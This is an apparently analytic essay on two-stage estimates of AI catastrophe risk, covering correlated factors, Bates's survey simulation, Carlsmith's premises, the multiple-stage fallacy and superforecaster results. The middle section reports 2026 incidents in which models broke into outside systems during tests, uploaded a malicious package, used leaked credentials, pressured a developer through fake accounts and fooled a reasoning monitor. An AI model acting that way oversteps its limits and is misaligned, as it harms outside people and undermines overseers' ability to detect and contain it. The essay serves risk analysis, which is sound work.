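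Common origins could also connect the stages, because Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models. Qureshi describes an experiment in which researchers taught a model to prefer owls and had it generate apparently meaningless number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, and the effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model. The experiment involved a harmless preference and didn't test monitors, but it suggests that related models can share traits that nobody would notice by reading their training data. A flaw in a model might therefore also be present in the monitor checking it.

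### Undetected, so probably unmitigated

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz objects that if a company has failed to detect such misalignment, it probably hasn't mitigated it either. He thinks Anthropic doesn't account for how wrong its picture of the world would have to be in that case.

The objection is that staff estimating P(H given M) here have to suppose that the company's arguments for "very unlikely" all led to the wrong answer. Some of those arguments relied on the company's ability to notice trouble, so staff can't assume that monitoring works as well as they believe today.

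The clumsy and patient types show how large the effect can be. Suppose the safeguards would hold against 90% of clumsy models and 20% of patient ones. They would then hold against 76% of all misaligned models before testing, which fits "somewhat likely" or better, but only about 42% of the misaligned models that passed.

Mowshowitz's argument doesn't show that safeguards would be useless. Some, such as limits on what a model can access, work whether or not anyone suspects the model. Monitoring also offers many chances to notice misbehavior over months of use, so a model that passed a short assessment by luck might still be caught. The company's failure to detect misalignment is weak evidence against the safeguards if it was due to bad luck. It is stronger evidence if the model can hide its aims from the assessment, because such a model might hide its actions from the monitors too.

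Anthropic hedges its claim with "somewhat likely", which Mowshowitz acknowledges is not a strong phrase, and lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. The higher overall rating allows for some of this, but it doesn't show how much less the company would trust its safeguards if it learned that it had missed pervasive misalignment.

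### Incidents that bear on both stages

When Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, it learned about both the models' dispositions and its own ability to notice and contain them.

In each of the four incidents covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database.

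Mythos 5 kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers made the evidence stronger, the model wrote more often that the internet might be real, but it carried on at about the same rate. It abandoned its original plan only when researchers inserted an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet.

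Another model, used internally for research, stopped after it recognized a real company's name. But when researchers replayed the scene from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would very probably stop within a few hundred, but if its decisions were closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

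In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. That explanation placed the problem almost entirely in the second stage. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behavior reckless, so P(M) had to change as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already attributed the incidents to both an operational security failure and alignment problems.

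The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed a breakout by its own models. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm there were no others. There was a fourth, from January, which the company found in August. Its first search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but not the set that contained this incident. A much wider search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious.

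Mowshowitz uses the delay against Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were behaving badly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence. If the company can miss open misbehavior for months, it has less reason to expect to quickly catch a model that is trying to hide.

If staff who started from the base example raised each factor by half after such a discovery, P(M) would rise from 5% to 7.5% and P(H given M) from 2% to 3%, so the risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.225%. Raising both isn't double counting, because the models' behavior and the company's slowness to notice it are different facts. If each team assumed that the incidents were mainly the other team's problem, both factors might stay unchanged.

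Several facts limit how far the incidents should raise the second-stage estimate, P(H given M), for ordinary use. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of released models, and Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. It believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The models also stuck to their assigned exercises and didn't coordinate with one another.

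But one result connects the stages directly, because the biased reasoning that made a model dangerous also made a monitor less effective. Anthropic tested a new kind of monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled it. A detection rate measured on models without that bias would be too high for this one.

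In AISI's tests of Mythos 5, the testers deliberately gave the model internet access, so isolation wasn't the problem there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the exercise allowed in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

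### When dependence lowers the risk

Dependence lowers the risk if developers put the tightest restrictions on the models they trust least. Suppose a company releases one model that it trusts, with a 2% chance of misalignment and a 3.5% chance of catastrophe if misaligned. It restricts another model, for which the chances are 8% and 0.5%. The averages are again 5% and 2%, but the average risk is 0.055%, little more than half the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the averages.

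Anthropic's handling of Model 2 is partly an example of this. As a precaution, the company at first limited internal use of the model to places with better controls, and it does not plan to release the model. But Mowshowitz can think of several good reasons not to release it, including that it may be specialized for internal work, so the decision isn't clear evidence that Anthropic trusts it less.

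Early warnings can also make the dependence negative. If alignment is hard, models probably misbehave more often while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe, which gives developers more chances to learn. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic made its monitoring more thorough, strengthened its test environments, set stricter requirements for outside partners, and added tests for the specific behaviors it had seen. It reports that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch those behaviors. The incidents raise P(M) for the models involved, but the response may lower P(H given M) for later ones.

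For this to work, people have to notice the warning, and the remedy has to cover more than the failure they noticed. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It now has one, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

Most warnings come from clumsy models, so the improvements may mostly protect against them. In the testing example, halving the harm from clumsy models would lower the risk after a pass only from 0.077% to 0.076%. Halving the harm from patient models would lower it to 0.039%, but patient models produce far fewer failures that developers can learn from.

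## How much does the result change when the structure changes?

Halving either factor of a two-stage estimate halves the product, but how an analyst combines estimates can matter much more. The answers to one survey of people interested in AI risk give a probability of catastrophe of 1.6% or 18.7%, depending on how the analyst averages and multiplies them.

### The less certain factor sets the range

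Suppose the company's staff think their 5% could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and their 2% by a factor of ten. Changing only the 5% gives a product between 0.05% and 0.2%, while changing only the 2% gives one between 0.01% and 1%.

If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 11 rather than 20, because the two numbers are unlikely to both be far off in the same direction. The squares of the errors add on a logarithmic scale, so the larger error accounts for most of the total. Learning the exact value of P(M) would therefore narrow the uncertainty only to a factor of 10, while learning P(H given M) would narrow it to a factor of two.

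### When the factors rise and fall together

As before, let p be the chance of a misaligned deployment in a given state of the world, and q the chance of catastrophe if there is one. When people think their estimate of a small probability could be off by some factor, rather than by some number of percentage points, their uncertainty is often described well by a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve.

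Let s and t be the standard deviations of log p and log q, and let r be the correlation between the two logs. The log of p × q is the sum of the two logs. If they vary jointly as bell curves, the sum follows a bell curve too, with variance

s² + t² + 2rst

The mean of a log-normal quantity is its median times the exponential of half this variance, so

mean of p × q = median of p × median of q × exp(s²/2 + t²/2 + rst)

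The terms s²/2 and t²/2 convert the two medians into means, whether or not p and q are correlated. Correlation adds only the last term, so it multiplies the mean by exp(rst). This is the covariance from the two-state example, written as a multiplier.

Suppose the median is 5% for p and 2% for q, with s = 0.8 and t = 1.0. Then about two-thirds of the values of p lie within a factor of 2.2 of its median, and about two-thirds of the values of q lie within a factor of 2.7 of its median.

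| Correlation r | Median of p × q | Mean of p × q | Middle 90% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.04% to 0.27% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.01% to 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.43% | 0.006% to 1.7% |

The mean is the staff's overall probability of catastrophe. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 almost doubles the mean, but the median stays at 0.1%. A company that published only its median would therefore report no change, even if it had discovered that the same weakness affects both its training and its safeguards.

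The formula fails when the probabilities get close to 100%, because a log-normal distribution has no upper limit. With the figures above, p exceeds 100% only about once in 11,000 draws, which is too rare to matter. But with a median of 5% and a log standard deviation of 2.5, the formula gives p an average of 114%. It also fails for numbers like Carlsmith's, most of which are well above 10%. Analysts can avoid the problem by using a bell curve for the log of the odds, p/(1 − p), which keeps every probability between 0 and 100%. The mean then has no simple formula, so they have to estimate it by simulation.

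### A simulation that turned 18.7% into 1.6%

The best-known attempt to put this kind of uncertainty into an AI forecast is by a health economist, Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey took for granted that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI) and asked for the probability of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's premises, each conditional on the ones before:

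| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
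| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The third step is there because the question was about AI out of human control, not AI that does what a malicious person wants. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When asked for the overall risk directly, respondents gave an average answer of 23.2%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. In 33.2% of the simulations the risk was below 1%, in about half it was below 3%, and in 7.6% it was above 35%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the danger.

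The results are low because an unusually low answer changes the product more than an unusually high one. If a typical answer is 60%, an answer of 10% divides the product by six, but an answer of 100% multiplies it by only 1.7. A single draw of 10% keeps the whole product at or below 10%, however high the other five are. With six draws per simulation, at least one is often low. The pattern was similar when Bates used only the experts' answers, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

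Bates wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker whose own estimate was 15%. In 2023 the essay won a $25,000 third prize in a later contest held by Open Philanthropy, which cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Which average is the probability of catastrophe?

If the 5,000 simulations represent worlds we might live in, the overall probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, 9.65%, rather than 1.6%. The 7.6% chance of being in a world where the risk is above 35% contributes at least 2.7% by itself, which is already more than 1.6%.

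The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose somebody picks one of two biased coins with equal probability and tosses it. One coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%. The same method gives 9.9% for tails, so the two probabilities add up to about 20%.

Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, which gives the right answer of 50% in this symmetric case but can give a wrong one in others. If the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the true chance of winning is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who stood to win $80 or lose $20 would gain $5 on average by taking the bet, but would turn it down if they believed the 9%.

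There is a reasonable case for geometric means when the numbers are several people's opinions about the same event. If three equally good forecasters give odds of 1 to 10, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 to 100, or about 1%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 3.4%, most of which comes from the most worried forecaster. Bates's figures began as opinions, so pooling them with a geometric mean at each step is defensible. But an analyst who then treats the combined results as possible worlds, and says that we probably live in a safe one, has to use the arithmetic mean of the risk across those worlds.

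The survey also probably reveals little about how risk varies across possible worlds. One respondent might answer 50% because the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might answer 50% because alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. They give the same answer but disagree about how many worlds are low-risk.

Bates took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations when there should be so many. It works there because how surprised we should be to see none depends on the chance that there are none, which we can't work out from the average number of civilizations. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had 10 billion civilizations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none.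 But a risk of catastrophe is already a probability, so averaging it over the possible worlds gives the chance we want.

Adding uncertainty can seem to raise or lower the risk, depending on what the analyst holds fixed. In the log-normal example with no correlation, adding uncertainty while holding the medians at 5% and 2% raises the mean of the product from 0.1% to 0.23%. If the analyst holds the means at 5% and 2% instead, the mean of the product stays at 0.1% and its median falls to 0.04%. Neither change reflects new information about AI. An analyst who widens the uncertainty therefore needs to know whether the original estimate was a median or a mean.

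The full range of results is useful to somebody deciding what to do. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of burning down each year. That figure is a weighted average of a 50% chance if a bad electrician wired the house and a 1% chance if a good one did. A fair insurance premium depends only on the 10%. But finding out who did the wiring would help the owner a lot, because they should replace bad wiring and can stop worrying about good wiring. Bates makes the same argument for more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and that recommendation doesn't depend on the 1.6%.

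### Mixing respondents removes their correlations

Picking each step's answer from a different respondent treats the steps as independent. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation draws each step from either forecaster at random, all six answers come from the second forecaster only one time in 64, and the average falls to 2.6%. Nearly all the simulated forecasts combine one forecaster's optimism about some steps with the other's pessimism about the rest, a combination neither forecaster believes.

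The effect in Bates's data is smaller but substantial:

| How the same survey answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average each step using geometric means of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix respondents at random, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
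| Mix respondents at random, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Mixing cuts the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.65%, mostly because it discards the covariance between steps. A few respondents skipped questions, which also affects the comparison slightly. Multiplying the six arithmetic means gives almost the same figure as mixing, without the 5,000 simulations.

Bates acknowledges that the method fails if the steps are correlated, and gives the example that if simulating a human brain turns out to be the easiest route to AGI, alignment might be easy too. Correlations between respondents' answers are harder to interpret. Someone may think that AI will be both hard to align and hard to contain because they expect it to be extremely capable. The analyst should keep that correlation because it reflects a real shared factor. But if some people are simply gloomier than others about every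 question, the correlation may reflect their temperament more than anything about AI, and there is a better case for discarding it. The survey can't separate these explanations. Since capability plausibly affects several of the steps, discarding all of the correlation is hard to justify.

The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates reran the simulation without the most extreme answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

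### Letting the order of events vary

The simulation changed the uncertainty about each step but kept Carlsmith's chain of steps. That chain contains no dates, so it can't represent the possibility that researchers solve alignment before a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. In a follow-up essay, Bates replaced the chain with a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war, where whichever happens first prevents the others.

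The simulation kept the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that only the structure would affect the result, and drew the dates at random from the survey answers. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. With the median dates, alignment would always be solved too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to come first, so some of the random draws put it first too.

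Part of the reduction is not reassuring, because it comes from futures in which a different disaster happens first. The model also treats alignment as a single breakthrough that removes the whole risk, which Bates admits is probably unrealistic. In the model, inventing AGI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to work on alignment. Forecasters such as Greenblatt, who expect AI to take over AI research around 2030, should therefore expect a much smaller reduction than a third.

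Other critics object that any chain of this kind makes catastrophe look like an unlikely accident, since every step has to happen. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, Nate Soares, prefers to ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. With fixed numbers the two versions are equivalent, because the chance of survival is one minus the chance of catastrophe. They give different answers when an analyst is very unsure of each step and reports the median rather than the arithmetic mean. If survival needs six uncertain things to go right, the median makes survival look unlikely, because of the same asymmetry that made catastrophe look unlikely in Bates's simulation.

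Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticizes "linear" models of risk that treat humanity's defenses as a series of layers. Grossi argues that somebody with no reason to favor one outcome over another should put the chance of doom higher than they might at first, because of how the layers relate to each other. One way this can happen is if the layers share an unknown failure rate. Suppose somebody gives each of four layers a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. But if the layers share a single failure rate, and every value from 0 to 100% seems equally likely, each layer still has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that all four fail is 20%.

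### One misaligned model, or at least one?

"A misaligned model is deployed" can mean that a particular model is misaligned or that at least one of the models in use is. If five developers each deploy one model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A company assessing its own release needs the 5% chance that its model is misaligned, while a forecaster assessing the risk to the world needs the 23% chance that at least one of the five models is. If each misaligned model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 0.1% from one company's model and about 0.5% from all five. A forecaster who took the 0.1% as the risk to the world would underestimate it by a factor of five. A company that multiplied the industry-wide 23% by its own 2% would get 0.45%, which is more than four times too high.

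Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment makes this confusion easy. Readers have taken it to imply both that at least one misaligned system will exist and that any given system has a fair chance of being misaligned.

The 23% figure also depends on the five developers succeeding or failing independently. If they train their models so similarly that either all five are misaligned or none is, the chance that at least one is misaligned drops to 5%. But there would then be five misaligned models, each with a separate 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so P(H given M) rises to 9.6%. The total risk is 0.48%, almost the same as before. Two forecasters could therefore nearly agree on the total risk and still report 23% × 2.2% and 5% × 9.6%, only because one thinks the developers' methods are more alike.

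These totals ignore how the models might affect one another. When the developers' results are independent, 90% of the futures with a misaligned model have exactly one, along with four aligned models that might help people notice or contain it. If all five models are misaligned, people don't have that help, and the models might cooperate with one another. Similarity between developers therefore probably raises the total by increasing P(H given M).

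The same ambiguity applies over time. Bates criticizes Carlsmith's structure for assuming that only one AGI is ever invented, although containing one system doesn't guarantee containing the next. A company that released ten models in a row, each with a separate 0.1% risk, would run a total risk of about 1%.

### What a network adds, and what it costs

A Bayesian network represents shared factors explicitly, with arrows from causes to effects and a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. One entry in the Future Fund's contest was a network of eleven yes-or-no propositions. Five are starting points, such as whether a workable AGI design exists. Five more depend on those, including whether the AI has misaligned goals, whether it can escape human control and whether people want to deploy it. The last is whether a misaligned AI causes an existential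 catastrophe. The network gives this a probability of 1.7% by 2070, or 5.3% if somebody has built AGI by then.

One of the network's starting points is whether the people deploying the AI fail to understand the system they are connecting it to. A two-stage estimate can hide a shared factor like this. If they do understand the system, a workable AGI has a 60% chance of having misaligned goals and a 60% chance of being able to escape control. If they don't, both chances are 80%. The network gives a 40% chance that they don't understand it by 2070.

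Averaged over both cases, each chance is 68%. Multiplying the averages gives a 46.2% chance that the AI is both misaligned and able to escape, while the network gives 47.2%. The shared factor hardly matters here because it changes each chance so little. If it had raised both chances from 10% to 90%, multiplying the averages would give 18%, but the correct answer would be 33%. An arrow from a shared factor to both stages is therefore not enough to show that the dependence is important, because that also depends on how much the factor changes each chance.

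Another part of the same network has a larger effect, and it lowers the risk. In the network, people are 80% likely to want to deploy an AI when they can't see its dangerous features, but only 1% likely when they can see that it has misaligned goals and can escape control. With the network's central values for 2070, the total risk is about 1.6%. It would be about 2.9% if people were 80% likely to want to deploy the AI whatever they could see. This dependence nearly halves the risk, but it relies on the assumption that people who see the danger will almost always not want to deploy the AI.

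The drawback of a network is the number of probabilities somebody has to supply. A proposition with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ of them, one for each combination of causes. The final proposition in this network has five causes, so it needs 32. The whole network has 73 entries, compared with six for Carlsmith's chain and two for the base example. Of the 73, 43 must logically be zero (for example, nobody can deploy an AI that nobody has built), which leaves 30 to estimate. According to the network's author, some of these are placeholders that no expert has yet studied.

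A company can get much of the benefit with far fewer numbers. It could add one shared factor with two states to the base example, such as whether a key claim about the model's capabilities is true. The estimate would then take five numbers instead of two: the chance that the claim is true, and values of p and q for each case. Three such factors would take 19. The first few factors are probably worth adding if they have large effects on both stages. After that, the staff may only be replacing one uncertain judgment with many.

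### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Every structure so far assumes that somebody has drawn it correctly. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an estimate of a very small risk is really an estimate of the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. Their main example is the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability of a catastrophe H is

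P(H) = P(A) × P(H given A) + P(not A) × P(H given not A)

Suppose the staff in the base example are 99% sure that their argument is sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it weren't. The total is then

99% × 0.1% + 1% × 10% ≈ 0.2%

A 1% doubt about the argument has doubled the estimated risk. It would also keep the total just above 0.1% even if better evidence cut the original product a hundredfold. Littlewood and Rushby's term C sets a similar minimum, but it covers a fault in the system's protection, while the fault here may lie only in the reasoning.

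Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculation. In one of their examples, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model was wrong even though the calculations were right. The bomb's designers expected about six megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. It did contribute, and the explosion was about 15 megatons. A two-stage estimate might go wrong in the same way if it counted one developer when there are five, or took the 2% from experience with well-behaved models.

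The 10% is the hardest number to justify. A flawed argument for safety doesn't show that something is dangerous, so P(H given not A) should be roughly what the staff would have believed if they had never heard the argument. If that was also 0.1%, allowing for a flaw changes nothing. The correction can also lower an estimate. Suppose a forecaster's argument gives a 50% risk, but the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The estimate should then fall to 46%. This is a small proportional change, because doubts about an argument have the most effect on estimates close to zero.

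The total in the base example below stays under 0.11% only if the staff are 99.9% sure that their argument is sound. A company that reports a risk of one in a thousand therefore needs to be more confident in its definitions, choice of structure and arithmetic than it could easily become by checking the 5% and the 2%.

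## Do people estimate better when the question is split?

Splitting a question tends to help when each part is easier to judge than the whole and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. Experiments support this for questions with known answers. The chance of an AI catastrophe isn't known, and some critics argue that splitting that question makes the estimate far too low.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

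Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) uses a forecast about Donald Trump as an example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

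Yudkowsky blames three habits. First, people forget to judge each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. To judge the fifth stage, Silver had to imagine a world where Trump had already won the first four, which would make Trump a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Even people who know this rule rarely update far enough on a success they are only imagining. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they multiply by stages the outcome doesn't require. Third, they avoid probabilities close to 100%, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. To match the markets, a forecaster would have needed something like 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded rash at the time. If nobody will give figures this high, a skeptic can make anything look improbable by listing more stages.

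Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a longer statement of the charge, concedes that a low initial probability for Trump may have been reasonable. If we use 74% for the last two stages combined and leave the first four at 50% each, Trump's chance rises only from 1.6% to 4.6%. One failed forecast is also weak evidence against a method. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman wanted to see more examples before anyone called it a fallacy. His probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely.

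A commenter doubted that Kaufman could have made that assumption properly. On Kaufman's figures, a patient had only about a 3% chance of being frozen successfully and staying frozen. If that did happen, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful business, which would make somebody more likely to develop a way of reviving people. Kaufman would have had to adjust most of about 30 probabilities for surprises like this one.

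In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflected the method of splitting the question into steps. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, they push each probability toward 50% and the product toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three in the short version. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

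Soares also tried both versions, and got 77% with three premises and 69% from quick guesses for six. Carlsmith's own estimate was slightly higher with six premises (5.1%) than with three (4.6%). If they had simply given every premise 50%, the three-premise estimate would have been eight times the six-premise one, and neither person's estimates differed by nearly that much.

Soares gives an example of a chain that leads to survival instead: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community that takes the problem seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% sound moderate, but their product is a 22.5% chance of survival.

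### What Carlsmith and Lifland say about it

Carlsmith replied that the survival list works only if humanity needs all three items, and humanity might well survive without one of them. Other outcomes do require several separate events. His example is winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A good breakdown has exactly as many stages as the outcome needs. If a hidden factor links the stages, such as whether Trump is an unusually effective campaigner, Carlsmith would turn it into a premise.

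Carlsmith partly agreed about the other habits. He thought very fast AI progress or general incompetence might link his premises, but he saw little connection between how easy alignment is and either how soon AI arrives or how well people respond. He could think of catastrophes that bypass a premise, but doubted that they made up close to half of the risk. He also thought any version of the argument had at least two separate stages, because AI has to arrive and people have to die as a result.

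Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, had a related criticism. With the six premises, readers are likely to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity. Lifland would rather ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system, much as board-game players aim for positions they expect to win from. With many developers, that state may be very hard to reach, so the right probabilities for some premises may feel overconfident. Carlsmith accepted that he could have said more in his report about the need for such a state. But estimating the chance of a good future in general would also mean including human misuse of AI, other disasters and much else that he had deliberately left out.

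### Two stages instead of six

Forecasters who avoid high probabilities lower the final estimate less when there are two stages than when there are more. Suppose the right probability for every stage is 95%, but a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%. The product falls from 74% to 26% with six stages, and from 90% to 64% with two.

When the correct probabilities are small, the same caution makes the estimate too high. If the staff in the base example raise 5% to 10% and 2% to 5% because the lower figures seem overconfident, they get 0.5% instead of 0.1%. This caution is therefore a reason to suspect that Soares's estimate is too low, as he does himself, but not that a developer's estimate is too low.

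A two-stage estimate also leaves out fewer routes to catastrophe than Carlsmith's chain. His chain excludes dangerous systems built out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, and those deployed by accident although they never looked attractive to deploy. Both cases count toward P(M), and P(H given M) covers whatever happens next. The two-stage estimate mainly omits catastrophes that happen without a misaligned model being deployed.

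With two stages, a forecaster can still fail to update on the earlier one, and that single failure can make the estimate much too low. In the example with easy and hard worlds, the deployment of a misaligned model raises the chance that alignment is hard from 10% to 85%. A forecaster who moves only halfway, to about 47%, puts P(H given M) at 24% instead of 42%, and the total risk at 1.4% instead of 2.5%. With six stages, a forecaster can make this adjustment in small steps, but with two they have to account all at once for the fact that a company trained a misaligned model, tested it, found nothing that made it stop, and deployed it.

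### How superforecasters answered Carlsmith's questions

Good Judgment, a forecasting organization, asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, paid for the project. The group included at least ten superforecasters with expertise in AI and at least eight without it. They first answered alone, then moved to a shared platform where other superforecasters joined them and they could question one another. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

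| Premise (by 2070) | Median, if the premises above are true | Running product | Compared with Carlsmith's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80% | 80% | 1.2 times |
| Incentives | 90% | 72% | 1.1 times |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 42% | 1.5 times |
| Power-seeking, with $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% | 0.4 times |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 0.5% | 0.1 times |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% | 0.4 times |

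The medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median answer for the overall risk was 1%, nearly five times as high. The timing of AI can't explain the gap. If dangerous systems were certain to be feasible, the first median would be 100%, and the product of all six would still be only 0.26%.

This looks like an inconsistency, but it could appear even if every forecaster were perfectly consistent. Three invented forecasters with two stages each are enough to show why:

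| Forecaster | First stage | Second stage | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Each forecaster's two estimates multiply to that forecaster's overall risk. But the product of the group's two stage medians is 0.25%, while the median overall risk is 1%. The two medians come from different people, and no one in the group gave both. With other numbers, the product of the medians can instead be higher than the median overall risk.

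To find real inconsistency, we would have to compare each superforecaster's stated overall risk with the product of their own six answers. A public spreadsheet gives individual probabilities, but from the first round rather than the last. The survey also described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked participants whether their product differed from the overall estimate they would have given directly, but the write-up doesn't tally their answers.

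The same project included a much shorter chain. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six premises. The later deadline must explain some of the difference, since it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. But a higher number from the shorter chain is also what a critic of long chains would expect.

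When the six premises are split into two stages after alignment difficulty, the superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mostly about the second stage. They put the chance of the dangerous situation arising at 42%, twice his 21%, but the chance of catastrophe if it does at 0.5%, one-fiftieth of his 25%.

Part of that fiftyfold gap may come from multiplying medians. But dividing the stated 1% overall risk by the 42% for the first stage still gives only about 2.4% for the second, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure. The last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, isn't the main cause either. Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, where he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises their second stage only from 0.5% to 1.2%. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will do enormous damage and whether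 people will then fail to stop them.

Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of his own view but did not change it much. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust their record on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower numbers.

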